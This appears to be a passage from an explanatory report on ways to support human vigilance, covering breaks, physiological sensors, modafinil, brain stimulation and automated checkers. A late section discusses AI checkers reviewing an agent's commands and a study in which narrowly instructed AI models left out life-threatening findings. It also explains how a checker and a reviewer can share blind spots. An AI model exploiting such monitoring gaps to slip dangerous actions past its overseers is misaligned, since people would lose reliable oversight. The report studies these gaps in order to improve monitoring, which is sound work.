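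The study's results are compatible with a modest fall in detection. The estimated odds ratio for finding a cancer was 0.998 for every five extra women, with a margin of error from 0.994 to 1.0008. If the effect accumulates steadily over 200 women, the odds of finding a cancer would be about 8% lower at the end, with a range from 21% lower to 3% higher. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite a Norwegian study of 610,104 women in which radiologists found about 5% fewer cancers after 100 cases, while false recalls fell by 19%. The two results may therefore differ less than they seem. In both countries, readers probably became more reluctant to call women back, so they mostly recalled fewer healthy women but may also have missed a few cancers.

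After a break, recall rates rose again. Frequent compulsory breaks could therefore lead to more unnecessary tests, which is one reason Taylor-Phillips and colleagues would let readers choose the length of their sessions. But the specialists in the study were already choosing their own breaks, and some may have stopped when they felt tired, so the result doesn't show what would happen if an employer made them carry on. The specialists also set their own pace, whereas someone watching a live process can't pause it to take a second look.

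Studies of baggage screening found something similar. In a field study that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe, screeners who worked for up to 60 minutes, with the option of taking a break, detected as many planted threats as those who worked for the usual 20. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, found no decline in performance over an hour of simulated screening, whether or not screeners took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes. Breaks reduced the screeners' distress, which is a good reason to offer them, but feeling better after a break seems to be weak evidence of detecting more.

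Very short pauses may achieve little. Robison and colleagues gave students ten seconds off about every minute and a half, and the performance of those who received no scores still declined sharply. The review *Rostering in Air Traffic Control* describes much of the literature on how long to work without a break as contradictory, possibly because the jobs studied differ so much. Rotating people between screens would change the task as well as the length of the watch, so evidence about breaks can't show whether rotation works.

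Breaks don't show people what they have missed. Letting people choose when to rest also depends on them knowing when they need it, although the mammogram readers seem to have managed well enough.

### Sensors that track the monitor

People fail to notice many of their own lapses in attention, but a machine might detect them. The most familiar example is a car system that reminds drivers to keep their eyes on the road. In the test-track experiment described earlier, such reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, but some drivers still crashed into an obstacle they were looking at. To do better, a system would have to detect whether drivers understand what they see.

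In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025) tried to measure this kind of understanding. Thirty-one people flew a simulated aircraft for 24 minutes while sensors recorded their eye movements, brain activity, heartbeat, breathing and sweating. The researchers stopped the simulation 12 times, blanked the display and asked 18 yes-or-no questions. Some questions were about the aircraft's current state, such as whether a pump was on. Others were about what the facts meant, such as whether a tank was filling, or about what would happen in the next 30 seconds.

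A model that combined all the sensors predicted about 41% of the variation in people's total scores. Its average error was 0.60 standard deviations, compared with about 0.82 for models trained on shuffled scores. A simpler model that used only eye tracking and electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, performed about as well.

These figures may overstate how well the models would work for a new operator. The researchers tested the models on held-out data, but the data came from the same people whose other results had trained the models. They also averaged each score with the scores from the trials before and after it, so the training and test data could overlap. Smith and colleagues caution that the signals may not yet be useful for intervening during real work.

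In *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support*, Zhou and Liao (2022) proposed an alarm controlled by brain activity. Their system would raise alerts on weaker evidence when it detected that someone was likely to miss hazards. Operators could instead decide how much help they need, but Zhou and Liao point out that people tend to overestimate their own performance.

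In a feasibility study, Zhou and Liao recorded the brain activity of 70 construction workers judging whether photographs of building sites showed a hazard. The workers were right about 59% to 66% of the time, depending on the type of hazard. Zhou and Liao sorted them into high, medium and low performers, then trained a neural network to identify a worker's group from about one second of brain activity. The network was right 66% to 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among three equally likely groups.

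This result only weakly supports an alarm that adapts to lapses. The network learned to identify which workers were generally good at the task, whereas the alarm would need to detect when a particular worker's attention had dropped. If recordings from the same worker were in both the training and validation data, the network may have learned to recognise individual brains. Zhou and Liao did not test live alerts, so the experiment does not show whether the system would help anyone find more hazards. The system would also give the most false alerts to the workers it classified as least able to spot hazards, who might be the worst at dismissing them.

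Measuring performance directly may work better than inferring it from physiological signals. Zhou and Liao cite an experiment by Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser in which some people received help identifying targets depending on how well they were detecting changes. These people had a lower workload and better situation awareness than those who got no help or constant help. This approach needs events with known answers, which a workplace could plant.

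A sensor could also help people judge their own attention by showing them afterwards when it seemed to have dropped. This would be useful only if the sensor detected their lapses better than they did, which neither Smith and colleagues nor Zhou and Liao tested.

### Stimulants and brain stimulation

Doctors prescribe modafinil for narcolepsy, and some armed forces have tested it on pilots. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* (Al-Shargie, Tariq and colleagues, 2019) reviews several of these tests. In one, ten pilots stayed awake for 37 hours, and 100 milligrams of modafinil improved their ratings of their own vigour, alertness and confidence. In another, 18 helicopter pilots reported that the drug maintained their alertness and situation awareness. These results are self-reports, though, and a drug could improve them without improving detection as much.

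The review *Stimulant abuse as a coping strategy* cites evidence that modafinil improves vigilance more in people who have lost sleep than in rested people, but also notes that one recent review denies that the drug improves thinking at all. Repeated doses did not prevent people from getting worse over a long period without sleep. The response also varies between people, according to the 2025 study *Stable interindividual differences in modafinil's effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation*, so a dose that helps one pilot may do little for another.

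Participants in that study tended to think flying was safer after taking modafinil than after a placebo. If the drug kept them more alert, they may have been right, so this alone is not evidence of overconfidence. Baranski and Pigeau reported in 1997 that modafinil made sleep-deprived people overconfident, and the 2026 review *Sleep deprivation* warns that repeated doses could have this effect. An overconfident pilot might keep flying when she should hand over. Sleep loss already makes people poor judges of their own impairment, and a drug that relieves the feeling of tiredness more than the impairment would make their judgment worse.

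Brain stimulation has even less consistent results. Transcranial direct current stimulation passes a current of one or two milliamps through the scalp to make brain cells more or less likely to fire. Al-Shargie and colleagues describe an experiment in which ten minutes of stimulation improved detection in a simulated air traffic control task, and another in which half an hour helped at least as much as caffeine. But in other experiments it increased mind-wandering without affecting accuracy, or made people perform worse by the end of the task.

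The experimenters stimulated different parts of the brain for different lengths of time and used different tasks, so these are not failed attempts to repeat the same experiment. Al-Shargie and colleagues also suggest that people's genes and initial performance affect how they respond. An employer would therefore have trouble predicting whether stimulation would help a particular operator. Al-Shargie and colleagues doubt that stimulation will ever be a practical way to improve vigilance, partly because nobody knows its long-term effects.

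### Leaving the watch to an automated checker

Another option is to have software do the routine checking and leave people with fewer but more important decisions. Anthropic's comparison with 1,053 testers suggests that this can stop many more clearly dangerous commands. It could also make human reviewers more accurate. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, and a checker flags nine of the dangerous ones and 50 harmless ones. Someone who reviews only the 59 flagged requests would find that 15% are dangerous, instead of 1%. This should weaken the low-prevalence effect, so the reviewer would probably miss a smaller share of the dangerous requests she sees.

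The tenth dangerous request gets through without anyone seeing it, so it matters what kinds of danger the checker tends to miss. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, found that a narrow instruction can make an AI model leave out a serious danger that it would otherwise report. Shin wrote 64 descriptions of medical scans, each of which mentioned a small growth in the lung and an unrelated, life-threatening problem, such as a collapsed lung. When Shin asked for all the important findings, the models nearly always reported the life-threatening problem. When he asked for a detailed assessment of the growth, they often left it out:

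| Model | Reported the life-threatening problem |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% |

Larger models were not consistently better. In a smaller test, GPT-5 never reported the problem in its valid answers to narrow requests, while Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83% to 96% of cases. Opus 4.8 usually mentioned the problem even when explicitly instructed not to.

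This resembles the case of the radiologists who missed a gorilla while searching for nodules, but the cause is probably different. The models could report the problem as soon as the question allowed it, so the instruction seems to have affected what they reported more than what they could detect. When Shin told them to mention nothing but the growth, every model in the main test followed the instruction and left the problem out. But a doctor who asks for a detailed assessment of a growth would still want to hear about a collapsed lung. Similarly, a checker told to look for commands that delete files might ignore one that sends private data to a stranger.

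Shin then added a second model to look for critical findings missing from the first model's report. In 24 cases with a life-threatening problem, the first model left it out every time, and the second model caught every omission. The second model also raised a false alert in 3 of 24 cases that had no such problem. The perfect score is encouraging but imprecise, since a checker that catches only 86% of omissions could catch all 24 by luck. The cases also covered only six different life-threatening problems, so they are less varied than their number suggests.

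### Why shared blind spots matter

A second checker helps only if it catches what the first one misses. The share of dangers that gets past both is

share that both miss = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

Suppose a checker misses 10% of dangers and a person misses 40%. If their misses are unrelated, only 4% of dangers get past both. But if the person misses 90% of the dangers that the checker misses, 9% get past both, only one percentage point fewer than with the checker alone. The person's overall miss rate could be 40% in both cases, so measuring the checker and the person separately would not show how often they miss the same dangers.

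Two monitors may miss the same problem because they are looking for the same thing or relying on the same information. Shin's second model had a broader instruction than the first, which is probably why it caught the first model's omissions. But it read the same description of the scan, so it could not have found a problem that the description left out. A doctor who reads only the first model's report is in a worse position, because she has no information about the problems it omitted. At least in some cases, she needs to see the scan or a separate report of it.

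When an automated checker does the monitoring, people need to know less about their own attention and more about what the checker misses. Planted dangers can reveal this too, and software can go through thousands of them without getting tired. Shin recommends comparing what a system reports when given a narrow task with what it reports when asked an open question. This would reveal dangers that the system misses because its task is narrow, but not those it cannot recognise at all.

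### Evidence from real work

The table ranks the supports by the strength of the evidence from real or realistic work, whether or not it is favourable. Breaks come first because researchers have studied them most thoroughly in real jobs, although the studies found that breaks had little effect on detection.

| Support | Evidence from real or realistic work | Does it improve detection? | Does it improve people's knowledge of their own detection? |
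|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks and shorter watches | Over 1.6 million women's mammograms in two countries, and an airport field study | Little or no gain for experts | No, breaks give no information about misses |
| Planted test events | Comparisons between airports | Probably, for the kinds of event planted | They supply a hit rate, but it may be too high for real threats |
| Automated checkers | Professional testers on simulated coding work | Yes, for clearly dangerous commands | No, and people must also learn what the checker misses |
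| Stimulants | Small studies of pilots, many relying on self-reports | Probably, for people who have lost sleep | They may make people overconfident |
| Regular scores | Soldiers in training | Yes in two recent student experiments, no in a third | Plausible but not measured |
| Sensors that track the monitor | Drivers on a test track | Reminders redirect drivers' eyes, but EEG-driven alerts are untested | Not tested |
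| Brain stimulation | A simulated air traffic control task | Inconsistent | Not tested |
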